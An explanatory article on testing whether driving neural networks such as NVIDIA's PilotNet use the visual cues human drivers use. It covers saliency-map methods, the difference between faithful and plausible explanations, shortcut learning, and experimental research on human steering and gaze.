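# Testing Whether Driving Networks Use the Cues Human Drivers Use

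## Driving networks, their explanations and the question being tested

A driving network is a neural network that turns camera images, sometimes with other inputs such as laser range measurements, into steering or a planned path. Engineers train it on recordings of people driving, adjusting the numbers inside the network until its output is close to what the people did. A cue is a feature of the scene, such as a lane marking or a road edge, whose state changes what the driver or the network does. A network can drive well and still rely on cues that no person would use. Researchers have several ways of testing whether a network's cues are the ones human drivers use. Many of these tests start from an explanation of the network's output, often a picture of the road with the supposedly important regions highlighted.

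The problem is about as old as the technique. In 1991 Dean Pomerleau, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, was teaching a network to steer a Humvee by driving it himself for a few minutes on each trip. One day the vehicle swerved at a bridge, and Pomerleau had to grab the wheel. He found the reason only after testing the network's responses to many different images, as Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* recounts. The network had been using the grassy roadsides to determine the road's direction, and this method failed at the bridge.

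### Learning to steer from recordings

Training a network to reproduce recorded human driving is called imitation learning, or behaviour cloning. The chip company NVIDIA built one such network, PilotNet, in 2015 and 2016, and *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes it in detail. Cars with three cameras behind the windshield recorded the road and the driver's steering. By late March 2016 the team had about 72 hours of driving, most of it from central New Jersey, in sun, rain, fog and snow. For lane following, they kept only the stretches where the driver stayed in a lane, and they over-represented curves so that the network would not be biased towards going straight.

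The network's target was the inverse of the turning radius, 1/r, with r in metres. A bend with a radius of 200 metres gives 0.005, and a straight road gives 0. The radius itself would have been an awkward target, because on a straight road it is infinite. Left turns count as negative and right turns as positive, so the number passes smoothly through zero as the wheel turns. If cᵢ is the recorded value for image i and ĉᵢ is the network's value, training makes this average over N images as small as it can:

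E = (1/N) Σ (ĉᵢ − cᵢ)²

Recordings of competent driving rarely show a car drifting off course, and a network trained without examples of drift has no basis for correcting it. The team therefore added images that showed the car off-centre or at an angle to the road. Some came from the left and right cameras. The team made the rest by warping real images as though the ground were flat, and paired each with a steering value that would bring the car back within two seconds. The flat-ground assumption distorts upright objects such as poles, trees and other cars. In the 2016 paper, the team judged these distortions harmless for training, but it later had reason to revise that judgement.

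The network has nine layers. The first rescales the pixel values and does not change during training. Five convolutional layers follow. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights across the image and records how strongly the pixels at each position match each grid's pattern. In PilotNet, the first three use 5 by 5 grids and move them two positions at a time, which shrinks the image. The other two use 3 by 3 grids and move them one position at a time. The results go to three fully connected layers, which combine information from the whole image into a single output, the inverse turning radius. The whole network has about 250,000 adjustable parameters. The designers meant the convolutional layers to extract features and the later layers to control steering, but they note that these two jobs are not cleanly separated in a network trained as a whole.

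On a typical drive from the team's office in Holmdel to Atlantic Highlands, PilotNet steered about 98% of the time, excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another. Recorded steering was its only training signal, and nobody had labelled lane markings or road edges for it.

Later driving networks handle more kinds of input and output. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reports a version of PilotNet that outputs a path of points through space, partly because the same steering angle takes different cars along different paths. The planner in *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) combines a front camera with all-round laser scanning and outputs a target speed and ten positions one metre apart. Some current systems are vision-language-action models, which take in images and text and produce a path and written reasons. NVIDIA's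 *Which autonomous driving models can explain their decisions in natural language* (2026) presents the company's Alpamayo 1.5 as one.

### The 2017 claim and the three questions inside it

PilotNet's designers had set out to avoid listing the things that matter on a road, which made the approach attractive but left them without a list to check the network against. A year later, in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network … Steers a Car*, Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017) said they wanted to know what the network had learned in order to improve the system and to create trust that it was attending to the cues essential for safe steering.

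They built a method that produces a saliency map, which is meant to score how much each region of an image matters to the network's output. On a marked road, the map highlighted the lane lines and the bases of other cars but not a nearly horizontal crosswalk line. On a street without markings, it highlighted the parked cars, and on another road, the grass at the edge. The authors concluded from these pictures that "PilotNet mirrors the way human drivers would use these visual cues."

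The evidence for the human half of that sentence is thin. The paper sets the maps beside no measurements of human drivers, only the authors' own sense (a reasonable one) of what a driver would use. The sentence also runs together three questions that can have different answers. Take the street with the parked cars:

- Does the explanation match human cues? That is, would a driver there also judge the edge of the road by the line of parked cars?
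- Does the explanation match what drives the network? The map might light up on the cars while something else in the image, perhaps the kerb, decides the steering.
- Does the network use the cue in the way a human does? A driver sees the cars as solid objects, any of which might pull out. A network could get the same steering from the dark strip underneath them, treating it much like a painted line.

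### Plausibility and faithfulness

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes between the plausibility and the faithfulness of an explanation. The paper is about language software, but the distinction also applies to driving networks. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, which for driving means how well it matches what people expect or where they look. Faithfulness is how well it matches what determines the network's output. A saliency map that highlights the lane lines of a motorway is plausible to almost anyone who drives. If painting the lines out of the image does not change the steering, the map was probably not faithful. A map that highlights a row of roadside billboards looks absurd, but it is faithful if the network steers by them.

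Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement has no place in a test of faithfulness. If people could tell by inspection whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning, they would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also object to scoring explanations against human-made answers, because those answers reflect what the model should have done, and a model's mistakes need explaining as much as its successes. The worst case, in their view, is a convincing but wrong explanation that somebody acts on. Zablocki, Ben-Younes and colleagues (2021) raise the same concern about driving systems in *Explainability of deep vision-based autonomous driving systems*, where they warn that an explanation made after the fact may be shaped by how well it persuades users.

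Faithfulness is harder to measure than to define because there is no independent record of the network's reasoning to compare an explanation with. Researchers therefore use indirect checks. Many of these are intervention tests, which change one thing in the image or the network and measure how the output changes. In a 2017 test, the NVIDIA team shifted the highlighted regions sideways, and the steering changed nearly as much as when they shifted the whole image. This is decent evidence about which parts of the image influence the steering, but little evidence about whether the network treats a parked car as a driver would.

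Every such check rests on assumptions. Erasing the top-scoring regions, for instance, makes most sense if each region contributes independently of the others, an assumption Jacovi and Goldberg describe without endorsing. They recommend asking how faithful a method is for a given model and set of inputs, rather than whether it is faithful outright. A map might be faithful enough on motorways but not at junctions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats faithfulness as an open validation problem, with conclusions that can vary by task and model.

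### Shortcuts, and what counts as using a cue like a human

Even a faithful map that highlights familiar objects does not show how the network uses them. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) describe the usual mistake as the "same strategy assumption", the belief that human-like performance implies a human-like method. Their example is a study of rats that seemed to navigate a maze by telling subtle colours apart but were in fact smelling the paint. When the experimenters controlled for odour, the apparent ability disappeared. Geirhos and colleagues adapt a rule from animal psychology to machine learning, which is that researchers should not credit a network with a high-level ability when a simpler trick would explain the result.

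A trick of this sort is a shortcut, a signal that predicts the right action in the training data but is not the reason that action is right. Ordinary test data will not expose a shortcut. In a toy example from the same paper, a network was trained to tell stars from moons in pictures where the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network learned the positions and ignored the shapes, and it scored well on new pictures laid out the same way. When the shapes appeared in other positions, its accuracy fell to chance.

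PilotNet had a similar problem before a public demonstration in Las Vegas in 2017. The engineers had trained it partly on recordings of the demonstration course. Shortly before the show, the fencing and banners around the course changed, and the car stopped keeping to its lanes. Retraining on site with new recordings fixed the problem. This suggests that the network had been using the banners to steer, which works only while they stay in place. It does not prove it, because the lighting in the new recordings was also different.

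Grass has been treated both as a misleading shortcut and as a cue that human drivers use. In 1991, reliance on grass sent Pomerleau's Humvee off course at a bridge. In 2017, the NVIDIA team offered a set of highlighted regions, including grass at the road's edge, as a sign of human-like driving. Both readings can be right, because human drivers use the edge of the grass too. But they also know that it marks the edge of the road, and on a bridge they switch to the railings or the kerb without much thought. A saliency map of a grassy road does not show whether the network can make that switch.

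### Open-loop and closed-loop testing

How researchers measure driving affects what they can learn about cues. Open-loop testing compares a network's outputs with recorded driving. Suppose the recorded driver's steering value in a bend is 0.005 and the network's is 0.004. The test records an error of 0.001 and moves on to the next image, which shows the road from the human driver's position. In closed-loop testing the network drives, so its outputs affect the images it receives next. The same small error moves the car towards the outside of the bend, the next image shows the road from there, and a network whose cue works only from the middle of the lane may fail. Zablocki and colleagues give this as one reason why test-set scores do not represent how a car would perform in the world.

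The 2016 PilotNet simulator worked in a closed loop. It warped each frame of a real recording to show what the camera would have seen had the network been steering, passed the frame to the network, moved a simulated car accordingly and repeated. When the car strayed more than a metre from the lane centre, the simulator counted an intervention and reset it. The team charged six seconds for each one:

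autonomy = (1 − interventions × 6 s / elapsed time) × 100%

Ten interventions in 600 seconds give 90%.

Closed-loop results can mislead as well. NVIDIA reports that in mid-2019 PilotNet's scores in a later version of the simulator kept rising while its driving on real roads became less stable. The tests had accidentally included recordings of lane changes, and networks trained only to stay in lane performed those lane changes perfectly. This helped Bojarski and colleagues work out that the networks were following distortions left by the flat-ground warping, which revealed where the human driver had gone.

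To measure the effect, the team drove one highway twice, once near the left edge of the lane and once near the right, and ran the networks on both recordings. A network that steers by the road should hold the same position in both, while one that steers by the distortions drifts to whichever side the human chose. If the human drove a metre off-centre each way and the network drove half a metre off-centre, the network scored 50%. Networks trained on human paths and tuned for the simulator often scored above 50%. Those trained on hand-marked lane centres scored under 5% and drove very well on the road. Some of the distortions were pixel-level effects that people can't see.

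### Who wants the answer

Developers want to know which cues a network uses so that they can repair it. If the cue is a banner or a warping artefact, they can change the training data before the car drives on a road where the cue is missing. A saliency map that looks plausible but may not show the cues the network uses can mislead them into thinking there is nothing to fix. NVIDIA's engineers use saliency maps to look for hidden bugs, but they also accept in their 2020 paper that "high performance inevitably comes at the price of fine-grained explainability."

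Safety drivers, who sit in test vehicles ready to take over, need to predict when the car will make a mistake. Kenny, Tomov and Shah (2024) tested a module that puts a planning network's reasoning into phrases such as "close to cyclist", in a real vehicle on a private track. The car kept stopping as it approached a cyclist, so the safety driver assumed it had detected the cyclist. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the explanations showed that the planner was not properly configured to detect cyclists and had chosen a path that would have ended in a collision. A separate emergency braking procedure was stopping the car. A driver who knows about this fault can slow down or take the wheel sooner.

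Regulators, courts and insurers want to certify a system beforehand or assign liability after a crash. Zablocki and colleagues expect them to need exhaustive, precise explanations meant for experts who have time to study them. For passengers, the explanations they list include persuasive ones, but an explanation built to reassure a passenger would be poor evidence in a crash inquiry. Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving*, add that regulators need transparency to audit a system at all. At the time of their review, no standard explicitly addressed driving systems that learn from data. The closest, ISO 21448, requires a measurable acceptance criterion for each hazard but does not define those criteria for AI functions.

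## Which visual cues human drivers use, and how this is known

Testing whether a network uses human cues requires measurements of those cues, which the 2017 PilotNet paper did not have. Psychologists have made such measurements, mostly for steering along a road. Asking drivers helps little, because eye movements are largely automatic and, as Lappi (2022) notes in *Gaze Strategies in Driving*, can surprise the people who make them. Researchers instead hide or alter parts of the scene to see whether the steering changes, or record where drivers look. The two methods give different impressions of how important the road just in front of the car is to drivers, which matters a great deal when gaze recordings serve as the standard for a network.

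### Steering with most of the road hidden

Land and Horwood (1995), in *Which Parts of the Road Guide Steering*, tested which parts of the view a driver needs. Their simulator showed the edges of a winding road, and they hid everything except one or two horizontal strips, each 1 degree high (about the width of a little finger at arm's length). They varied the strips' vertical position and the car's speed, and compared the results with steering on a fully visible road. They measured precision as one divided by the standard deviation, in metres, of the car's position in the lane, so a driver who typically strays by 25 centimetres scores 4, and one who strays by 50 centimetres scores 2.

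At low speed, drivers needed only one strip, as long as it lay 7 to 8 degrees below the horizon. For an eye 1.1 metres above a flat road, a point α degrees below the horizon is 1.1/tan α metres away, which puts this strip 8 or 9 metres ahead. At higher speed, drivers needed both this strip and a second strip 2 to 4 degrees below the horizon, or roughly 16 to 31 metres ahead. With both in view, they steered as well as they did with the whole road visible.

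Drivers who saw only the far strip steered smoothly but drifted out of position. With only the near strip they held their position but steered jerkily, as Lappi and Mole (2018) recount in *Visuomotor Control, Eye Movements, and Steering*. Land and Horwood concluded that the far strip gives the curvature of the road and the near strip gives the car's position in the lane. A slow driver can manage with the near strip because errors in position build up slowly enough to correct. At high speed they build up too fast, so the driver has to respond to a bend before reaching it. The best position for the far strip was therefore farther ahead at higher speeds, staying 0.8 to 0.9 seconds ahead of the car (about 13 metres at 15 metres per second and 26 metres at 30), while the best position for the near strip did not change.

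This conclusion rested on only three drivers making five drives each. Chatziastros, Wallis and Bülthoff later ran a similar experiment and found that adding a far strip did not help drivers stay near the lane centre. Neumann and Deml (2011), in *The Two-Point Visual Control Model of Steering*, then reproduced the original result with more people. They had 42 students drive a simulated lane 3 metres wide, with sharp bends of 47 metres radius, at about 15 metres per second. The students saw either the whole road or two strips, one 8.3 metres ahead and one 0.85 seconds ahead. When they could look where they liked, their position varied by roughly 26 centimetres with the strips and 28 with the full road, a difference that could easily be chance. Their heading was significantly steadier with the strips.

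Neumann and Deml suggest that the earlier attempt failed because its bends were gentler and because it measured distance from the lane centre rather than how much the car wandered. Both explanations are plausible, but their own analysis excludes eight of the 42 students, mostly for straying too far out of the lane. Nearly all the straying happened when only the strips were visible, so two strips may not have been enough for about one driver in five.

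### The two-point model

In *A two-point visual control model of steering*, Salvucci and Gray (2004) turned this division of labour into an equation. The driver in their model uses a near point in the middle of the lane and a far point further along the road, and needs only the direction of each. This spares the driver from having to judge curvature, which people do badly. Markkula, Benderius and Wahde (2014), in *Comparing and validating models of driver steering behaviour in collision avoidance*, set the equation out clearly. With F for the angle between the car's heading and the far point, and N for the same angle to the near point, it is:

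dδ/dt = k₁ (dF/dt) + k₂ (dN/dt) + k₃ N

Here δ is the steering wheel angle, so the left side is how fast the driver turns the wheel. The three k values are gains that set how strongly the driver responds, and they differ between drivers.

- k₁ (dF/dt) responds to movement of the far point. As a bend comes up, the far point slides sideways, and the driver starts to turn while the car is still in the middle of its lane.
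- k₂ (dN/dt) responds to movement of the near point, and so steers against a drift as it begins.
- k₃ N keeps the wheel turning for as long as the near point is off to one side. Without this term, a driver could hold both points still while travelling half a metre off-centre indefinitely.

Suppose a car travelling at 20 metres per second on a straight road is at the lane centre but points half a degree too far to the right. Let the near point be 5 metres ahead and the far point 100 metres ahead, with gains of 20, 9 and 10 per second. These are the values that Alizadeh, Moghadam and colleagues (2019) used for simulated cars in *Automated Lane Change Decision Making using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, borrowed here for the arithmetic. In a tenth of a second the car moves 1.7 centimetres to the right. This shifts the direction of the near point by 0.2 degrees and that of the far point by only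 0.01 degrees. The near point is now 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 degrees to the left of the car's heading. Over that tenth of a second, the driver turns the wheel to the left by

20 × 0.01 + 9 × 0.2 + 10 × 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.2 + 1.8 + 0.7 = 2.7 degrees.

Almost all of this correction comes from the near point. At the start of a bend, however, the far point can prompt steering by itself. If it swings 0.1 degrees to the left before the near point has moved, the driver turns the wheel by 20 × 0.1 = 2 degrees, even with no error in lane position.

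In simulation, the model reproduces steering through bends with parts of the road hidden, recovery from a drift, lane changes and differences between individual drivers. It has matched recordings of individual drivers' steering less well. *Generalized two-point visual control model of human steering for accurate state estimation* (Mai, Sears and colleagues, 2024) fitted the model to one driver's 30-second run in a simulator and applied it to nine drivers on a straight road. It explained less than 10% of the variation in any driver's steering. An extended version, with a longer memory and a term for the car's sideways speed, explained at least 86%. However, the paper's version of the original model adds successive angles together, while Salvucci and Gray's uses the change between them, and this difference may account for some of the poor fit.

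A model that fit human steering better would not settle which cues people use either. In *Steering bends and changing lanes*, Okafuji, Mole and colleagues (2018) point out that a model can produce human-like paths from two points even if people do not rely on those two points alone. Assuming that people use the model's cues because their paths are similar would be the "same strategy assumption" that Geirhos and colleagues warned about in machine learning.

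### Optic flow

The two-point model leaves out motion. As a car moves, the texture of the road and verges streams across the driver's view. This pattern, called optic flow, carries information about the car's speed and direction. Land and Horwood's simulator showed only road edges, so their drivers had little flow to use. When Chatziastros and colleagues added texture to the road surface, drivers kept closer to the lane centre whichever strip they could see.

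Other experiments have made flow conflict with the road edges. In 2013, Kountouriotis and colleagues put different textures on the two sides of a simulated road. When one side produced no flow, drivers veered towards it, even though they could see both road edges. Researchers later moved the simulated ground independently of the edges, so that the flow indicated the wrong speed, and this also made drivers stray from their line.

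Okafuji and colleagues tested whether flow affects steering only through the near and far points. Twenty drivers looked at a cross on the road ahead while the simulator hid the ground texture, the road edges or both, in either the near or the far part of the scene. The edges strongly influenced steering, and flow clearly contributed separately. Flow's contribution did not follow the division into near and far points, and its pattern across the whole scene seemed to matter.

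A network that receives one frame at a time, as the 2016 PilotNet did, could rely on road edges as a driver does, but it could not use optic flow. Comparing highlighted regions of a still image would also not reveal a driver's use of optic flow, because a highlighted patch of asphalt does not show whether the driver was using its position or its motion.

### The tangent point or the future path

Eye-tracking studies have raised a different dispute, about what drivers look at in a bend. Land and Lee reported in 1994 that, in the first second after drivers began to turn, their gaze was within 3 degrees of the tangent point more than 75% of the time. The tangent point is where the inside edge of the bend appears, from the driver's seat, to reverse direction. Land and Lee proposed that drivers track it because its direction reveals how sharp the bend is. If the inside edge has radius r and a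 car following the bend is a distance d from that edge, the angle θ between the car's heading and the tangent point is given by

cos θ = r / (r + d).

For a car 1.5 metres from the edge, a curve with a radius of 100 metres gives an angle of about 10 degrees, and one with a radius of 50 metres gives about 14. A driver who roughly knows the distance to the edge could therefore estimate the curvature from a single angle.

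The rival view is that drivers look at places they intend to drive over. In the version Kandil, Rotter and Lappe (2009) describe, the driver fixates a spot on the future path, follows it until it gets uncomfortably close to the car, and then picks a new one. Gaze would still land near the tangent point much of the time, because the future path runs close to it. The two accounts are hard to separate using gaze position alone, since any area large enough to allow for measurement error is likely to include both targets. Studies have reported gaze within 2 degrees of the tangent point anywhere from 10–15% to 50–60% of the time.

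Lappi, Pekkanen and Itkonen (2013), in *Pursuit Eye-Movements in Curve Driving*, looked at how drivers' eyes move. In a steady bend, the tangent point stays in nearly the same place in the windscreen, so an eye tracking it should be nearly still relative to the car. A fixed spot on the road slides across the view against the direction of the turn, at about half the car's rate of rotation. Seventeen drivers each took a long right-hand motorway ramp 16 times, turning at about 14 degrees per second. Their eyes repeatedly drifted down and to the left and then jumped back, and their gaze lay mostly above the tangent point and often beyond it. This favours the account in which drivers look at points on their future path.

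Drivers could be aiming at the tangent point while the moving scene drags their eyes away by reflex. That reflex would have to respond to motion over a wider area, because the flow at the tangent point runs straight down and the eyes also moved strongly to the left. Nobody had established what that area would be. Itkonen, Pekkanen and Lappi (2015), in *Driver Gaze Behavior Is Different in Normal Curve Driving*, found that drivers told to watch the tangent point could steer successfully, but their eyes did not move as they do in normal driving. They do not rule out that drivers sometimes use the tangent point, but suggest that the reference points may vary with the bend and the driver.

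In Mars and Navarro's *Where We Look When We Drive* (2012), 17 simulator drivers spent 72% of the time looking within 5 degrees of the tangent point, but they most often looked about 1 degree to the road side of it. A driver looking along the planned path would have been 2.6 degrees away. The result therefore doesn't neatly fit either the account that drivers look at the tangent point or the account that they look along their planned path. The most common gaze direction met the road about 48 centimetres from the edge line, roughly where the inner wheel would pass. Mars and Navarro suggest that drivers watch a limit they do not want to cross, using the tangent point as a landmark.

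*Can gaze control steering?* reports that simple controllers supplied with drivers' gaze could steer through simulated S-bends. Gaze therefore carries useful steering information whichever account is right. But on the inside of a bend, a patch of recorded gaze a few degrees wide can cover the edge line, the tangent point and the planned path together. If a network's saliency map highlights the same patch, the match does not show which of the three the network and the drivers were using.

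### Cues that drivers use without looking at them

Land and Horwood's experiment showed that drivers need to see the near part of the road, yet experienced drivers hardly ever look directly at it. In *Systematic Observation of an Expert Driver's Gaze Strategy*, Lappi, Rinkkala and Pekkanen (2017) found that when an expert driver looked at the road, it was almost always at the far part. Experienced drivers can monitor the near lane edges with peripheral vision, which covers everything outside roughly the central 4 to 5 degrees around the point of gaze.

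Neumann and Deml tested whether drivers can steer using only peripheral vision of the near edge lines. In half of the runs, the students had to keep their eyes on a target in the far strip, and an eye tracker checked that they did. The edge lines in the near strip were then about 10 degrees to either side of where they were looking. Peripheral vision was enough for most of the students. Those in the final analysis steered as precisely as they did when they could look anywhere. The students who strayed out of the lane did so most often when they had to look at the target and had only the two strips to steer by.

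Vater, Wolfe and Rosenholtz (2022) reviewed 60 studies of driving, walking and flying in *Peripheral vision in real-world tasks*. They report that drivers use road markings in the periphery to centre the car, but do so less well when the markings are not available on both sides. Peripheral vision is poor at fine detail and at separating objects that are close together. A driver can use it to notice that a road sign has changed, but has to look at the sign to identify it. A lane line is easier to use because it has high contrast and even a small movement shows that the car is drifting.

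Drivers can also respond to some hazards before looking at them, although the evidence is thinner. Vater and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment by Huestegge and Bröcker as an example of people acting before they fixate, but the experiment used still images on a screen. They also describe drivers who did better when lane-change signals appeared in their peripheral vision than when the signals appeared where they were looking. In a laboratory walking study, when obstacles suddenly appeared in their path, people reacted without looking down at them.

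A gaze record omits some of the cues a driver used and includes things that have no bearing on the steering, such as scenery and the satnav. Lappi warns that nobody can tell the purpose of a fixation from its position. The position is also uncertain in a moving car, where Lappi, Pekkanen and Itkonen put their tracker's accuracy at 2 to 3 degrees. If a driver's eye is 1.1 metres above a flat road and the driver looks at a point 20 metres ahead, an error of 2.5 degrees up or down could place that point anywhere from 11 to 97 metres away. Averaging gaze over time loses more information, because it hides the way the eye follows one spot and then jumps to another.

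Human drivers use the lane lines 8 metres ahead but rarely look directly at them, so comparing a network's saliency map with human fixations can be misleading. If a network also steered by those lines, a faithful saliency map would highlight them, few recorded fixations would fall there, and the network would look unlike a human driver. A network that ignored the near lines could match the fixations better. Hiding strips of the image from the network, as Land and Horwood did with people, would test more directly whether it uses this cue.

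### How cue use varies with experience and task

Because experienced drivers can monitor lane-keeping cues peripherally, they can look at the far road more than novices do. They also tend to scan more widely and may glance further ahead. A novice's gaze record might therefore show more of the cues used for lane keeping than an expert's, even though the expert is the better driver to imitate. Limited evidence suggests that racing drivers keep their gaze very steady, far up the track, and take in most of the rest peripherally.

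Where drivers look also depends on whether they are steering. In half of Mars and Navarro's runs, an automatic controller turned the wheel while the participants kept their hands on it and watched for obstacles. In these runs, the share of time they spent looking near the tangent point fell from 72.2% to 67.5%, and they looked more often towards the exit of the bend. The shift is small, but it is a reason to be cautious about gaze data from people who watch a drive without steering.

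Drivers rely partly on information that is not in the image. In *Does spatial knowledge of road layout play a role*, 30 people drove ten trials, either on the same track each time or on a new one. By the tenth trial, those who knew the track steered more steadily, but only in fog. Drivers can also steer through short periods with no view of the road, but not through every manoeuvre. When Wallis and colleagues removed all visual feedback during a simulated lane change, drivers turned towards the other lane but left out the opposite turn that would have straightened the car. A brief glimpse of the road after the first turn was enough for them to complete the manoeuvre correctly. A cue that matters so briefly would have little effect on an average over a whole drive.

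Drivers seem to use different cues in emergencies. Markkula and colleagues studied 24 truck drivers as they swerved around a braking vehicle on a slippery simulated road. The best description of the swerve was a single burst of steering with a fixed duration and a size the driver had set beforehand to suit the situation. Afterwards the drivers steadied the truck largely by steering against its rotation. When the researchers fitted the two-point model to the same drivers, the typical near and far points were 16 and 123 metres ahead, much further than the strips that Land and Horwood's drivers needed.

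## How saliency and attention maps are made, and what they leave out

Researchers have to hide parts of the road or record eye movements to find out which cues a person uses. With a network, they can inspect all the internal numbers and compute a map of its supposed cues directly. These maps tend to look alike, with bright patches over a road scene, but they come from different calculations, each of which ignores something about how the network produces its output.

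### VisualBackProp step by step

NVIDIA made PilotNet's maps with VisualBackProp, a method for debugging steering networks as they drive. Bojarski, Firner and colleagues (2016), in *VisualBackProp*, build it from the feature maps in the convolutional layers. Each feature map is the grid of match scores for one learned pattern. The method assumes that the maps in deep layers, near the output, contain mostly relevant information, though they are coarse. Maps in shallow layers, near the image, are sharper but contain more irrelevant detail. VisualBackProp uses the coarse maps to filter the sharp ones:

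1. Run the network on the image, and average the feature maps in each convolutional layer into a single map. The network has already replaced negative values with zero.
2. Enlarge the deepest averaged map to the size of the map one layer closer to the image.
3. Multiply the two maps, position by position.
4. Enlarge the result, multiply it by the next map, and repeat until the result is the size of the input image.
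5. Rescale the values to run from 0 to 1.

For example, a two-layer network might process an image that is a single row of four positions and produce a deep map of [0, 2] and a shallow map of [1, 1, 3, 1]. Enlarging the deep map gives [0, 0, 2, 2], and multiplying that by the shallow map gives [0, 0, 6, 2], which rescales to roughly [0, 0, 1, 0.33]. The shallow layer responded to the left half of the image, but the zero in the deep map removed that response. In the right half, the enlarged deep map has the same value at both positions, so the difference between them comes from the shallow map. Similarly, the deepest map in one of the paper's networks is a single row of 17 numbers. It can separate left from right, but all the information about height in the image has to come from the shallower layers.

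The method is fast because it reuses numbers the network has already computed. It took 2.0 milliseconds per image, compared with 24.6 for layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method that divides the output among the neurons of each earlier layer in turn. The two methods produced very similar maps, but this is only mildly reassuring because nobody knew what the correct map was, and Bojarski and colleagues note that such methods had no standard scoring procedure.

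### What the maps showed

To test the method, the team trained two networks on 190,000 grey-scale road images from an open dataset to predict only the steering wheel angle. They mapped the same image at six points during training, from a tenth of an epoch (one pass through the training data) to 32 epochs. The maps gradually came to highlight the lane markings. This is the paper's best evidence that the maps reflect learning. The image and the network's design stayed the same, so a fixed tendency to highlight bright lines cannot explain the change.

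The other observations come from individual test images. When the left lane marking disappeared from one frame to the next, the highlighting moved to the right marking. On a road crossed by shadows, the maps highlighted only the stretches of marking between the shadows. In a sharp turn where the network's steering was off by almost 21 degrees, the map highlighted what the team called a low-quality cue. The networks also seemed to ignore horizontal markings, which are of little use for deciding where to steer.

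In one set of images, the map highlighted other cars instead of the lane markings the team would have expected. A car ahead usually follows the lane, so its position predicts the recorded steering fairly well. The map does not show whether the network was following the cars, avoiding them or doing something else. The team chose these images and did not report how often each pattern occurred.

### What the formula leaves out

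The paper's Theorem 1 gives the score that VisualBackProp assigns to a pixel X:

φ(X) = c · γ(X) · Σ_P Π_{e ∈ P} aₑ

Here γ(X) is the pixel's value and c is a constant. Each P is a path from the pixel through the network to the last convolutional layer. Each e is one connection on that path, and aₑ is the activation of the neuron it leads to. The formula multiplies the activations along each path and adds up the products. In the toy case, the third position has one path, with activations of 3 and 2, so its value is 3 × 2 = 6.

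Bojarski and colleagues derive this formula as an approximation to a fuller measure of contribution, which replaces each aₑ with wₑaₑ/(aₑ + bₑ), where wₑ is the connection's weight and bₑ is the neuron's bias, a learned offset. They argue that the difference is small when the grids of weights are small. However, a connection with a negative weight suppresses the next neuron, and the simpler formula counts it as a positive contribution.

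A larger omission is that neither formula includes any weights from PilotNet's three fully connected layers, because every path stops at the last convolutional layer. Replacing all of those weights with random numbers would make the car steer erratically but leave the saliency map unchanged.

Suppose the last convolutional layer has one feature map that responds to a lane line and another that responds to grass, and both have an activation of 2. VisualBackProp averages them, so the line and the grass count equally. If the later layers multiply the lane-line activation by 0.001 and the grass activation by 0, the network steers by the line. If the two weights are swapped, it steers by the grass. VisualBackProp produces the same map in both cases because it leaves out those later layers. Going by the layer sizes in the paper, they hold about 85% of the weights in one of the two networks.

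Kobayashi and Enomoto (2021), in *Towards Autonomous Driving of Personal Mobility with Small and Noisy Dataset*, noticed this problem while training an electric wheelchair to drive itself and halt at a stop sign. They extended the method back through the fully connected steering layers, keeping only the strongest 10% of connections. In their example, the original map highlighted a whole shelf on the right, while the extended map highlighted mainly the shelf's upper part, which held distinctively coloured objects. Including these layers can therefore change which cue a map appears to show. But they judged the new map better because it looked natural, which makes it plausible but doesn't show that it is faithful to what the network uses.

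VisualBackProp can reasonably be defended on the grounds that training the whole network together blurs the line between feature extraction and steering, as Bojarski and colleagues noted. During training, steering errors pass back through the fully connected layers and adjust the convolutional ones. Features that never help with steering get little reinforcement, which would explain why lane markings emerged as features but horizontal lines did not.

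Given this reply, highlighted features are probably useful for steering somewhere in the training data, but that doesn't show that they decide the steering in a particular image. For example, a network may learn to detect grass for country roads and lane lines for motorways. On a motorway with a grass verge, the map could then highlight both even if the later layers use only one. NVIDIA's separate test provides better support for PilotNet's maps, because shifting the highlighted regions changed the steering.

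### Gradient maps and Grad-CAM

Gradient methods take the steering layers into account. A gradient map scores each pixel by the derivative ∂ŷ/∂x, which is how much the steering output ŷ would change for a tiny change in the pixel's value x. Randomising any layer between the pixel and the output will generally change the score.

A gradient measures how sensitive the output is to a pixel, which is different from how much the pixel contributes to the output. If a network's output is 3x₁ + x₂, with pixel values x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 5, the gradients are 3 and 1. The first pixel scores higher, although the whole output comes from the second. Multiplying each gradient by its pixel value gives 0 and 5, which matches the contributions here. Bojarski and colleagues gave this difference as their reason for avoiding gradients in VisualBackProp.

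Gradients can also be zero for a cue that matters. Suppose the output rises with the brightness of a lane line up to a brightness of 1 and is then flat. At a brightness of 2, a tiny change does nothing, so the gradient is 0, but removing the line would change the output by 1. Integrated Gradients deals with this by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline image x̄, often a black one, to the real image x:

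IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂ŷ(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂xᵢ dα

For the lane line, the average slope between 0 and 2 is 0.5, so the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, the full effect of removing it. But a black baseline introduces a new omission, because any black pixel has xᵢ − x̄ᵢ = 0 and therefore scores zero. If a network steers by the dark strip underneath parked cars, this map would hardly show it.

Grad-CAM works on the feature maps of the last convolutional layer. It was designed for classifiers, where it explains the score for one class, but the same calculation works for a steering output:

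M = Σₖ wₖAₖ, where wₖ is the average of ∂ŷ/∂Aₖ over all positions

Aₖ is the k-th feature map, and wₖ measures how strongly the output responds to it. In the earlier example, the weight would be 0.001 for the lane line and 0 for the grass, so the grass would disappear from the map. Grad-CAM therefore captures the output's response to each feature, which VisualBackProp misses, but only at the coarse resolution of the last convolutional layer.

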